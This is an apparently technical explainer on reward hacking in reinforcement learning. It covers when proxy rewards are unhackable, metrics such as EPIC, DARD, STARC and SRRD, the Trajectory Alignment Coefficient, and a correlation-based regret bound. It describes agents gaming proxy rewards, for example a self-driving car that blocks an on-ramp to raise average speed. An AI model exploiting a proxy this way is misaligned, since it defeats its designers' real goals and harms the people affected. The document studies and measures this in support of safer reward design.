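Some reward functions have no non-trivial simplification even on a finite set. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test:

1. Sort the policies into groups with equal value under R.
2. Within each group, take the differences between the policies' visit counts. Let t be the number of independent directions among all these differences.
3. Let D be the number of independent directions among the differences between all policies in the set.

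A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when t is at most D − 2.

The reward function is a vector in D dimensions. To preserve a tie, it must stay perpendicular to the difference between the tied policies, so each independent tie removes one dimension. If only one dimension is left, the vector can only change length or reverse. Changing its length preserves the ranking, unless the length becomes zero, which makes the reward function trivial. Reversing it reverses every preference. If two or more dimensions are left, the vector can turn until another preference becomes a tie.

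| Policies and reward function | t | D − 2 | Non-trivial simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| four deterministic policies, R3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| four deterministic policies, R1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| π00 and π11 only, R1 | 0 | −1 | no |

R1 has no non-trivial simplification because its one tie already fixes the line along which its arrow must point.

These results depend on computing D from the differences between the lists of visit counts. Skalse and colleagues define dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which gives D = 3 for the four lists, although their differences span only a plane. With D = 3, the test for R1 would be 1 ≤ 1, which would wrongly imply that a simplification exists. The proof of Theorem 3 also supports using differences, since it treats a reward function as trivial only when its arrow has length zero. That is correct in the plane of differences, but in three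 dimensions an arrow perpendicular to the plane would also give all four policies the same value.

The same confusion affects Corollary 3, according to which a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a finite set has at least two policies and R gives them all different values. The last row of the table is a counterexample. The corollary's proof relies on two linearly independent visit counts, but the counterexample has only one independent difference between visit counts. The corollary holds if the visit counts do not all lie on one line, which Theorem 2 also requires. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem but does not mention the corollary.

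A simplification may exist even when there are many ties, because several ties may involve the same difference in visit counts. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that an agent can pass in several ways before doing something else. Suppose two equally long routes lead around the obstacle to three possible destinations, and the reward depends only on the destination. The six policies form three tied pairs. The policies in each pair differ only in their route, and the difference in visit counts is the same for all three pairs. So t is 1, while D is 3, one for the route and two for the destinations. The test is 1 ≤ 1, which holds, so the designer can simplify further by tying two destinations. With only two destinations, D would be 2 and the test would fail, because tying the destinations would make all policies equal.

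### Infinite sets without an open subset

Some infinite policy sets, such as a line or a curve in the drawing, are too thin to contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues do not fully characterise these sets, but they give two examples with different outcomes. In both, the true reward function ranks three policies C < B < A, and a proxy ties B and C below A. The main version of the paper mistakenly prints the same formula for both sets, but the workshop version has the correct ones.

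The first set consists of A and the line segment from B to C. In the two-state example, let A be π10, B be π01 and C be π00, and let R3 be the true reward function and R1 the proxy. The segment contains the policies that never leave state 0 and move from state 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. R1 gives all of them a value of 1, R3 gives them values from 1 to 2, and π10 has a higher value than any of them under both. R1 is therefore a simplification of R3 on this infinite set.

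The second set is the whole outline of the triangle ABC. It includes the side from π00 to π10, which contains the slightly altered versions of π00 that R1 ranks above π01 and R3 ranks below π01. R1 and R3 are therefore hackable on the outline.

Every proxy has this problem on the outline unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward function. The same is true on a set with an open subset. For every true value between the lowest and the highest, two different sides of the triangle contain policies with that value. If a proxy ranked one of these policies above the other, moving the lower-ranked one slightly along the outline would give it the higher true value while the proxy still ranked it lower, which would be a reversal. An unhackable proxy must therefore tie them, and this fixes the direction of its arrow unless the proxy is trivial.

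Thin sets of policies arise naturally when an agent cannot see its state. For example, the policies available to the blind controller form a curve. Raising its probability of choosing action 1 from 0.75 to 0.9 lowers the value under R1 from 3.25 to 3.16 and raises the value under R3 from 5.88 to 6.04. R1 and R3 are therefore hackable on this curve, even though the controller can adjust only that one probability.

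### Choosing from a fixed list of policies

Finite policy sets describe training poorly, because learning algorithms usually adjust action probabilities continuously, and a softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly 0. Computers store these probabilities with limited precision, so the set of policies is technically finite, but Theorem 2 is of little use on such a dense set. The more policies the set contains, the closer an unhackable proxy must be to the true reward function.

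The range of unhackable proxies for R3 shows how quickly this happens. Suppose we add 18 randomised policies to the four deterministic ones. Each behaves like π10, except that in one of the two states it stays put with probability 0.1, 0.2, …, or 0.9.

| Policy set | Cost of staying in 0 divided by cost of staying in 1, for non-trivial unhackable proxies |
|---|---|
| four deterministic policies | 2 or more |
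| the same four and 18 randomised ones | 3.27 to 3.86 |
| all stationary policies | exactly 3.5 |

Finite policy sets are more realistic after training, when a designer must choose which of a few saved versions of a model to deploy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward function are unhackable on this set, and the designer can measure proxy values accurately. If one candidate alone has the highest proxy value, no other candidate has a higher true value. If several tie for the highest proxy value, at least one of them has the highest true value in the set. For example, with R3 as the true reward function and [2, 6; 0, 2] as the proxy, π11 and π10 tie for the highest proxy value, so the designer has to compare only these two by other means.

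Theorem 2 does not help the designer find such a proxy, because its proof starts from the true reward function. But partial knowledge may be enough, such as knowing only that one mistake is at least twice as bad as another. Skalse and colleagues also released software that lists every achievable ranking and its simplifications for a given environment and policy set. If the environment is small enough to write down, a designer could use the software to see which distinctions a proxy can safely drop.

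The guarantee covers only the candidates on the list. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a similarly limited guarantee, which covers only a trained policy and a reference policy. Its method repeatedly trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and the reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. This guarantee holds once the trained policy stops changing. The proof assumes optimal training and error-free preferences that cover every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce.

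Further training can lead to policies outside this set of two. In the paper's experiments, longer training on the corrected proxy maintained or improved true performance in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually worsened it in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes.

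## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

R2 is hackable with R1, and so is the nearly identical copy of R1 that has 2.001 in place of the 2. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish R2 from the copy, but a distance between reward functions would.

The most obvious distance between two reward tables, the length of their difference, does not reliably reflect how differently they order policies. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R2 − R1 is [1, −1; 1, −1], so R2 is at distance 2 from R1. R1's double is farther away, at 3.74, and so is its shaped version [−1, 1; 3, 1], at 2.45, even though both order every policy exactly as R1 does. The tables 0.01 · R1 and −0.01 · R1 are only 0.07 apart, although they order all policies in opposite ways.

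Another option is to train an agent on the proxy and measure the true value of the resulting policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the proxy. A good result can also be misleading. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. R1 and R2 would also pass this test, because π10 is the best policy under both.

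### Removing shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which they believe to be the first method to compare reward functions numerically without training a policy. EPIC replaces each reward function with a standard representative, chosen so that shaped versions of the same reward function have the same representative. It then rescales the representatives to a common size and measures how far apart they are. Later distances follow the same steps.

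EPIC's representative, the canonically shaped reward, is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, S′ and A are random variables drawn independently, the first two from a distribution over states and the third from a distribution over actions, both chosen by the user. Shaping cancels out of the formula. If shaping raises the potential Φ(s) by 1, it lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1, but it also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1, which the formula subtracts. The term with s′ cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the average potentials that the other two introduce.

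The remaining steps use the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical tables, which ignores differences in scale. The user supplies a coverage distribution, which gives the weight of each transition in the correlation. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated tables and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

If all the distributions are uniform, R1 and R2 both have an average reward of 1.5 in each state, so the formula subtracts 1.5 from every entry. The canonical tables are [−1.5, 1.5; 0.5, −0.5] and [−0.5, 0.5; 1.5, −1.5]. Their correlation is 3/5, and the EPIC distance is √0.2, or about 0.45.

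EPIC is a pseudometric, which means it behaves like an ordinary distance except that it can be 0 for two different reward functions. This exception is necessary because different reward functions can be equivalent. EPIC is still symmetric, and the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the true value lost by relying on the proxy. If R is the true reward function, R′ the proxy, and π and π′ are their best policies, then

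J(π) − J(π′) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D(R, R′) / (1 − γ), with J measured under R.

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the reward table, and K is large enough that neither best policy ever makes a transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. Because D is calculated without the transition function, a single distance limits the regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, which a test of a trained policy can't do.

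The bound is loose, however. For R1 and R2 with uniform coverage, K is 4 and the bound exceeds 100, although the values under R1 only range from 1 to 5 and the actual regret is 0.

### Rewards for impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it uses rewards for moves that the agent cannot make. This is deliberate, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. But it is a problem when the reward function is a neural network trained only on real transitions, because the network's output for impossible ones is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

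Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still combine S′ with an S″ that never follows it, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but the two states are close together.

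Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They learned one reward function by regression on a shaped version of the true rewards and another from preferences between trajectories, then trained a policy on each.

| Learned from | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance from true reward | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
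| preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the much worse reward function as slightly closer to the true reward, while DARD ordered the reward functions correctly. In a second environment, one reward function equalled the shaped true reward on possible transitions and was random noise on all others. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward.

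DARD needs a transition model that stays accurate in deployment, although learned models gave nearly the same distances as exact ones in most tests. It also works poorly when transitions near a state have almost equal rewards, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is the negative distance to its goal. Subtracting the local average then leaves mostly the noise in the reward function.

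### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from a 2023 paper by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, is a family of distances based on the equivalence theorem. It treats the environment differently from EPIC and DARD, and removes redistribution over next states as well as the scaling and shaping that they remove.

A STARC metric has three parts:

- a canonicalisation function c, which is linear and maps two reward functions to the same table exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution;
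- a norm n, which measures the size of c(R), so that s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)) has size 1 (if c(R) is 0, s(R) is 0 too);
- a distance m between the standardised tables, so that d(R, R′) = m(s(R), s(R′)).

m can be any ordinary distance that comes from a norm, or anything within constant factors of one, such as the angle between the two tables.

The simplest choice of c uses the state values V of some fixed policy, such as the uniformly random one:

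c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], with S′ drawn from T(· | s, a).

Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels too. For example, under the random policy, V is 3 in both states for R1, while for the shaped table [−1, 1; 3, 1] it is 1 in state 0 and 3 in state 1. VAL maps both tables to [−1.5, 1.5; 0.5, −0.5]. The policy must be the same for every reward function. The optimal advantage function, which uses the values of the best policy, isn't linear in the reward, so it doesn't qualify.

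Another choice is to take the smallest table that shaping and redistribution can produce, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this version to state how far a learned reward function may be from the true one. For R1 the smallest table comes from shaping with Φ(0) = 3.2 and Φ(1) = 2.8, and for R2 from the same potentials swapped:

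- c(R1) = [−1.6, 1.2; 0.8, −0.4]
- c(R2) = [−0.4, 0.8; 1.2, −1.6].

Both tables have a squared length of 4.8, and their dot product is 3.2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3.2/4.8 = 2/3, which is an angle of about 48 degrees. The drawing of visit counts showed R1 and R2 at right angles only because its coordinates stretch the plane. After dividing each table by its length, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 · 2/3), or about 0.82. VAL gives 0.89 for the same pair. Skalse and Abate halve the distance so that it lies between 0 and 1, as EPIC does.

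### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC distances to be small exactly when it is safe to optimise one reward function in place of the other. They measure safety by worst-case regret. For a true reward function R and a proxy R′, this is the largest possible fall in true value, J(π) − J(π′), when a policy π is replaced by a policy π′ that has at least as high a value under R′. Dividing this fall by the range of J, the difference between the best and worst true values, makes the result independent of the scale of R.

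The bound for EPIC covers only a switch from one best policy to another, whereas worst-case regret covers every switch that does not lower the proxy value. R1 and R2 have the same best policy, so the regret between best policies is 0. Among the four deterministic policies, the worst switch is from π11 to π00, which lowers the R1 value by 2, half of its range of 4. The loss is larger when all stationary policies are considered. The policy that always moves from state 0 and moves from state 1 with probability 0.4 has a value of 4 under R1 and 3 under R2, while π00 has a value of 1 under R1 and 3 under R2. Switching from this policy to π00 therefore lowers the R1 value by 3, three quarters of the range, without lowering the value under the proxy, R2.

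Two properties connect a distance d with worst-case regret in a given environment.

- d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all R and R′, no move that the proxy permits loses more than U · d(R, R′) times the range of J.
- d is complete if there is a constant L above 0 such that, for all R and R′, some move that the proxy permits loses at least L · d(R, R′) times the range of J. In addition, d must be 0 when both reward functions are trivial.

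A distance measure is sound if a small distance guarantees low regret, and complete if a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has high regret.

Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics are sound (Theorem 1) and complete (Theorem 2). For the version with the smallest tables, one can see why from the visit counts. Let u and u′ be the standardised tables of R and R′, and let F and F′ be the visit counts of π and π′. The loss, in units of u, is

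⟨u, F − F′⟩ = ⟨u − u′, F − F′⟩ + ⟨u′, F − F′⟩.

The last term is at most 0, because π′ scores at least as high as π under the proxy. The first term is at most the distance d (the length of u − u′) times the length of F − F′. The loss is therefore at most d times the largest distance between two points of the polytope. The range of J under u is at least the polytope's width in its narrowest direction, so we can take U to be the largest distance divided by the narrowest width. In the two-state example, this ratio is about 1.25.

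Completeness holds because, from a policy in the interior of the polytope, one can move a short distance in any direction. If u and u′ differ, some such step lowers the true value without lowering the proxy value. The loss approaches zero only as the angle between u and u′ does.

Here are the distances from R1 to four other reward functions, with R1 as the true reward function. Both distance measures use a scale from 0 to 1, and EPIC again uses uniform distributions.

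| Compared with R1 | EPIC | STARC, smallest tables | Worst-case regret as a share of R1's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 doubled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shaped R1, [−1, 1; 3, 1] | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| R2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

For R2 and R3, the regret is a little under twice the halved STARC distance.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances lie within constant factors of each other, so a new distance with the same guarantees can't be fundamentally different from STARC metrics. But the constant factors matter in practice. The theorems establish that U and L exist, but not that they are close to 1, and two STARC metrics may rank two proxies differently by their distance from the true reward function.

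### Why EPIC has neither property

EPIC gives a larger distance from R1 to its shaped version than from R1 to R3, even though the shaped version orders all policies as R1 does and R3 doesn't. This happens because the table [−1, 1; 3, 1] already averages over next states. If we had applied the shaping separately to every combination of state, action and next state, EPIC would give 0. The averaged table differs from that version only on the four transitions that never occur, so they account for the whole distance of 0.32. Since EPIC can give a positive distance between equivalent reward functions, it is not complete.

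EPIC is also unsound in some environments. Suppose we add a reward of 100 to both R1 and R2 for taking action 0 in state 0 and landing in state 1, which never happens in the two-state example. No policy's value changes, and the worst-case regret is still three quarters of the range. But both tables now have a very large entry in the same position, so their correlation rises to 0.9995 and the EPIC distance falls from 0.45 to 0.016. Adding a large enough reward brings the distance as close to 0 as we like.

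This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because the bound is proportional to ‖R‖, the size of the whole table, which the useless reward also increases. Skalse and colleagues argue that a designer needs to know what share of the achievable reward could be lost, and that ‖R‖ doesn't measure this.

Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can guarantee a positive lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if actions don't affect the next state and rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same value, so optimizing a proxy causes no regret. EPIC takes into account transitions that are impossible in one environment because they might occur in another, which is sensible if the deployment environment is unknown. STARC's guarantees, by contrast, hold only for one transition function and one discount factor.

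DARD depends on the transition function but is still not complete. Skalse and colleagues give an environment in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies tie under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. DARD's representative is also not always a shaped version of the original reward function, so it may order policies differently. As far as Skalse and colleagues report, nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

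### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested how closely 223 measures, made by combining different representatives, norms and distances, correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They generated the environments at random, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
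| STARC with VAL, sums of squares | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's representative in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance. The norm mattered for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 when the comparison used only the largest entries. The experiment measured the regret between best policies, whereas the theorems use worst-case regret, so perfect correlation is impossible. For instance, R1 and R2 have a regret of 0 by this measure but a distance of 0.82. The rewards were random, so the experiment doesn't show how the measures compare on reward functions that people write or algorithms learn.

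In large environments, one can only estimate a STARC distance by sampling transitions and training a network to predict V. Skalse and colleagues tried this with VAL in Reacher, measuring distance on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| the same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| a reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| a random reward | 1.38 |
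| the negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first is too high, since the true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues suspect that this is because the estimate adds up absolute errors, which can't cancel. The last estimate is too low, since the true distance is 2, so errors can also lower estimates. They seem to move every estimate towards √2 (about 1.41), the distance between unrelated reward functions. A designer could use such estimates to rank several proxies, but couldn't combine them with the soundness theorem to certify that one proxy is safe.

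### Comparing rewards from few transitions

Often the only data are recorded transitions with their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that such records contain few of the possible combinations of state, action and next state. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will see fewer than 400 of them, however long it runs.

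EPIC's averages then lack most of their terms, and shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, adding random shaping 1,000 times. The canonical reward of a given transition should be the same every time, and it was when the sample included all transitions. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of them were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

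Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds its averages from states that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. S₃ stands for all starting states in the sample and S₄ for the states that follow them. The first three averages remove the potentials of s and s′, as in EPIC, but leave behind those of S₁ to S₄. In EPIC such leftovers cancel because S and S′ have the same distribution. Here the distributions differ, so the four extra terms cancel the leftovers instead. Only the last two terms combine states that may not follow each other in the data.

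Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the error from shaping that fails to cancel. The relative error is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics. It also divides each error by the number of terms in that method's formula, which favours the method with the longest formula.

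Nyanhongo and colleagues computed reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, then used each distance to find a reward function's nearest neighbours and identify which agent it came from. They tested four kinds of reward function in each of seven domains, from grid worlds to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24, though often by only a few percentage points. With StarCraft II's own game scores as rewards, for example, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

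They did not test STARC, arguing that calculating value functions can take about as much compute as the training these methods are meant to avoid. That may overstate the compute needed for VAL, which only evaluates one fixed policy, without improving it.

### Comparing a reward function with a ranking

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all compare one reward function with another. To judge a proxy with them, one needs the true reward function, which is rarely available. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, compares a reward function with a person's preferences instead. The person ranks some trajectories, or says which of two is better for some of the pairs. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

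(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

In a driving example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a reward function assigns a return of 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. They agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

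The formula can also compare two reward functions. Of the six pairs of deterministic policies, R1 and R2 rank three in the same order and one in opposite orders, and each ties one pair that the other doesn't, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. The coefficient is 0.91 for R1 and R3, and 0.18 for R2 and R3. It counts reversals regardless of how much value they involve, and it covers only the items in the ranking. For example, R3 and the table [0, 4; 2, 2] have a coefficient of 1 on the deterministic policies but rank some randomised policies differently.

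*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert", but the ranking actually came from the task's own performance measure. Each participant worked under all three conditions.

| Information shown | Chose the reward function that trained better agents | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
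|---|---|---|
| reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| with the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. These comparisons leave out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

In this small environment, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but other environments may need more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studied a realistic racing game, found that the coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce preferred drivers only when the set of preferences was large enough. The paper's design loop collected just 10 preferences per round, for at most four rounds.

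### The coefficient as a training objective and a benchmark

In 2026 Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into something an algorithm can optimise. Counting pairs doesn't work for this, because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the counts unchanged. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with the average of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The number α sets how sharply the curve rises. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for an agreement and −1 for a disagreement.

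Because tanh is flat at both ends, a comparison that the reward model gets badly wrong has almost no effect on training. The standard cross-entropy loss instead keeps adjusting the model strongly to correct the error, even if the label is wrong. This made a difference in Gran Turismo 7, where Muslimani and colleagues learned the reward weight for progress along the track from 1,429 comparisons labelled by lap time. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and drivers that averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, while cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average of 277.7 seconds. On Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad in 70% of tests with Soft-TAC, 50% with cross-entropy and 100% with the environment's built-in reward. The difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was not statistically significant.

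Other researchers now use the coefficient to score methods for learning rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports it for three simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or stand. The rewards learned by its method came closest to the true reward for two bodies, with scores of 0.72 and 0.63. For the third, its method scored 0.60 and an older method scored 0.88.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient as their main measure. Their method has language models propose the features of a reward function, then learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. On a simulated diabetes task with a realistic written description of the goal, the method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model to write the reward function directly. They prefer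 the coefficient to the performance of trained policies because finding the best policy is intractable in their environments, and because the coefficient accounts for all trajectories, not only the best ones.

The 500 evaluation trajectories came from training on the true reward function. An agent trained on the learned reward might behave in ways that none of them contain, so a high score doesn't rule out reward hacking.

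### What each method requires

The methods differ more in the information they need than in their arithmetic.

| Method | What the user must supply | What a good score guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | both reward functions, including on impossible transitions; γ; distributions over states, actions and transitions | low regret between best policies, relative to the size of the reward table |
| DARD | as for EPIC, plus a transition model | no proven limit on regret |
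| STARC with VAL | both reward functions; γ; transitions sampled from the environment; the values of one fixed policy | low worst-case regret in that environment |
| SRRD | a sample of transitions with both rewards; γ | low regret as the exact distance approaches 0 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | a ranking of trajectories; their returns under one reward function | agreement on the ranked trajectories only |

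Gleave and colleagues suggest ways to use a distance when the true reward function is hard to evaluate or unavailable. If people can judge individual transitions, a designer can collect enough judgements once to build a good stand-in. When the stand-in is within ε of the true reward function, any candidate's distance from the true reward function is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. If the true reward function is unavailable, a designer can learn several reward functions by different methods and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues consider a large cluster more likely to be correct because several methods gave similar results, but methods trained on the same flawed judgements could also give similar results that are wrong.

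## Judging a proxy against a base policy

Distances such as STARC compare two reward functions over everything an agent could do in an environment. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour instead and look for a reward that tracks what they want there. Laidlaw and colleagues base a definition of reward hacking on this habit. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy while people drive normally, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. But an agent trained to maximise average speed stops its car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, while the drivers behind the stopped car never arrive.

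### Correlation on familiar behaviour

The definition depends on a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. It has two parts:

- R′ is an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two reward tables have a correlation r above 0, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the base policy visits it.
- The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises R′ has a lower true value than the base policy.

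Laidlaw and colleagues objected that earlier definitions made unhackability too strict for any realistic proxy and didn't specify how low the true value must fall before a result counts as hacking. Correlation is a much weaker requirement, since the proxy can be wrong by any amount in states the base policy never visits. It still excludes absurd proxies such as −R, which has a correlation of −1 with R. The threshold for hacking is the base policy's true value, because a designer whose trained agent falls below it would have done better to keep the base policy.

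Suppose the base policy in the two-state example chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, so that it visits all four state-action pairs equally often. R1 and R2 then have a correlation of 0.6. The best policy under R2 is π10, which has a value of 5 under R1, compared with 3 for the base policy. R2 is therefore not a hackable proxy for R1 in this sense, even though the two reward functions rank π00 and π11 in opposite orders.

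R2 is not a proxy for R1 if the base policy instead moves with probability 0.999 in both states. Nearly all the policy's rewards are then for moving, which earns 3 in one state and 2 in the other under R1, and the reverse under R2. The correlation between the two rewards is therefore −0.97.

The table [4, 3; 2, 1], used as a proxy for R1, differs from it only in giving 4 instead of 0 for staying in state 0. Under the base policy that almost always moves, its correlation with R1 is 0.98. Yet its best policy, π00, stays in state 0 and has the lowest possible value under R1, so fully optimizing the proxy lowers the true value from just under 5 to 1. If R1 is instead the proxy and this table the true reward, the proxy is not hackable, because π10 then ties with the base policy. The new definition therefore lacks the symmetry that made the original so strict.

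Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy also has a gap, because it considers only the policies that maximise the proxy. Skalse and colleagues compared every pair of policies because training may stop early. A small change to the coin-tossing policy can raise its value under R2 from 3 to 3.2 and lower its value under R1 to 2.8. Laidlaw and colleagues would call this reward hacking if it happened, but it doesn't make the proxy hackable under their definition.

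A second gap is that potential shaping changes the correlation. Shaping R1 with Φ(0) = 12 and Φ(1) = 0 gives [−6, −9; 8, 1], which ranks all policies the same way R1 does. Under the coin-tossing policy, the shaped reward's correlation with R1 is −0.03, so it doesn't count as a proxy. Removing shaping before measuring the correlation, as STARC does, would avoid this.

### A lower bound on the true gain

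The definition leads to a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy. Measure each policy by its average reward per step, which is J multiplied by 1 − γ. The gain of a new policy is the increase in this average over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. Let μ be the occupancy measure of the new policy and μ₀ that of the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far apart they are:

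χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

It is 0 when the two policies visit everything equally often, and infinite if the new policy does something that the base policy never does. For a finite χ², Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof is short:

1. Rescale both reward functions so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z′ for the proxy.
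2. The difference Z′ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. It is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain.
3. Changing the policy changes the average of this part by Σ (μ − μ₀) · (Z′ − rZ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the variance, 1 − r², times χ².
4. The change in the average is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the bound.

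Here is the guaranteed true gain when χ² is 1:

| Correlation | Proxy gain of 1 | Proxy gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.73 |

A negative entry means the new policy could be worse than the base policy. The column for a proxy gain of 1 is the best possible case, because the same inequality shows that the proxy gain never exceeds √χ². To reach that limit, a policy must change its visits exactly in proportion to the proxy reward. In general, the guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². This threshold is 44% of the limit at a correlation of 0.9 and 87% at 0.5. The paper's main text says the bound decreases as the correlation rises, but under its formula the bound increases.

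Moving from the coin-tossing base policy to π10 gives a χ² of exactly 1 and a proxy gain of 0.89 under R2. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.16, which means π10 has a value of at least 3.35 under R1, and its actual value is 5.

Maximising the right-hand side of the bound means training on the proxy value minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The base policy scores 0 on the bound, so any policy with a positive score must have a higher true value. Such a policy may not exist, even when some policy beats the base policy under both reward functions. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where this happens for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1.

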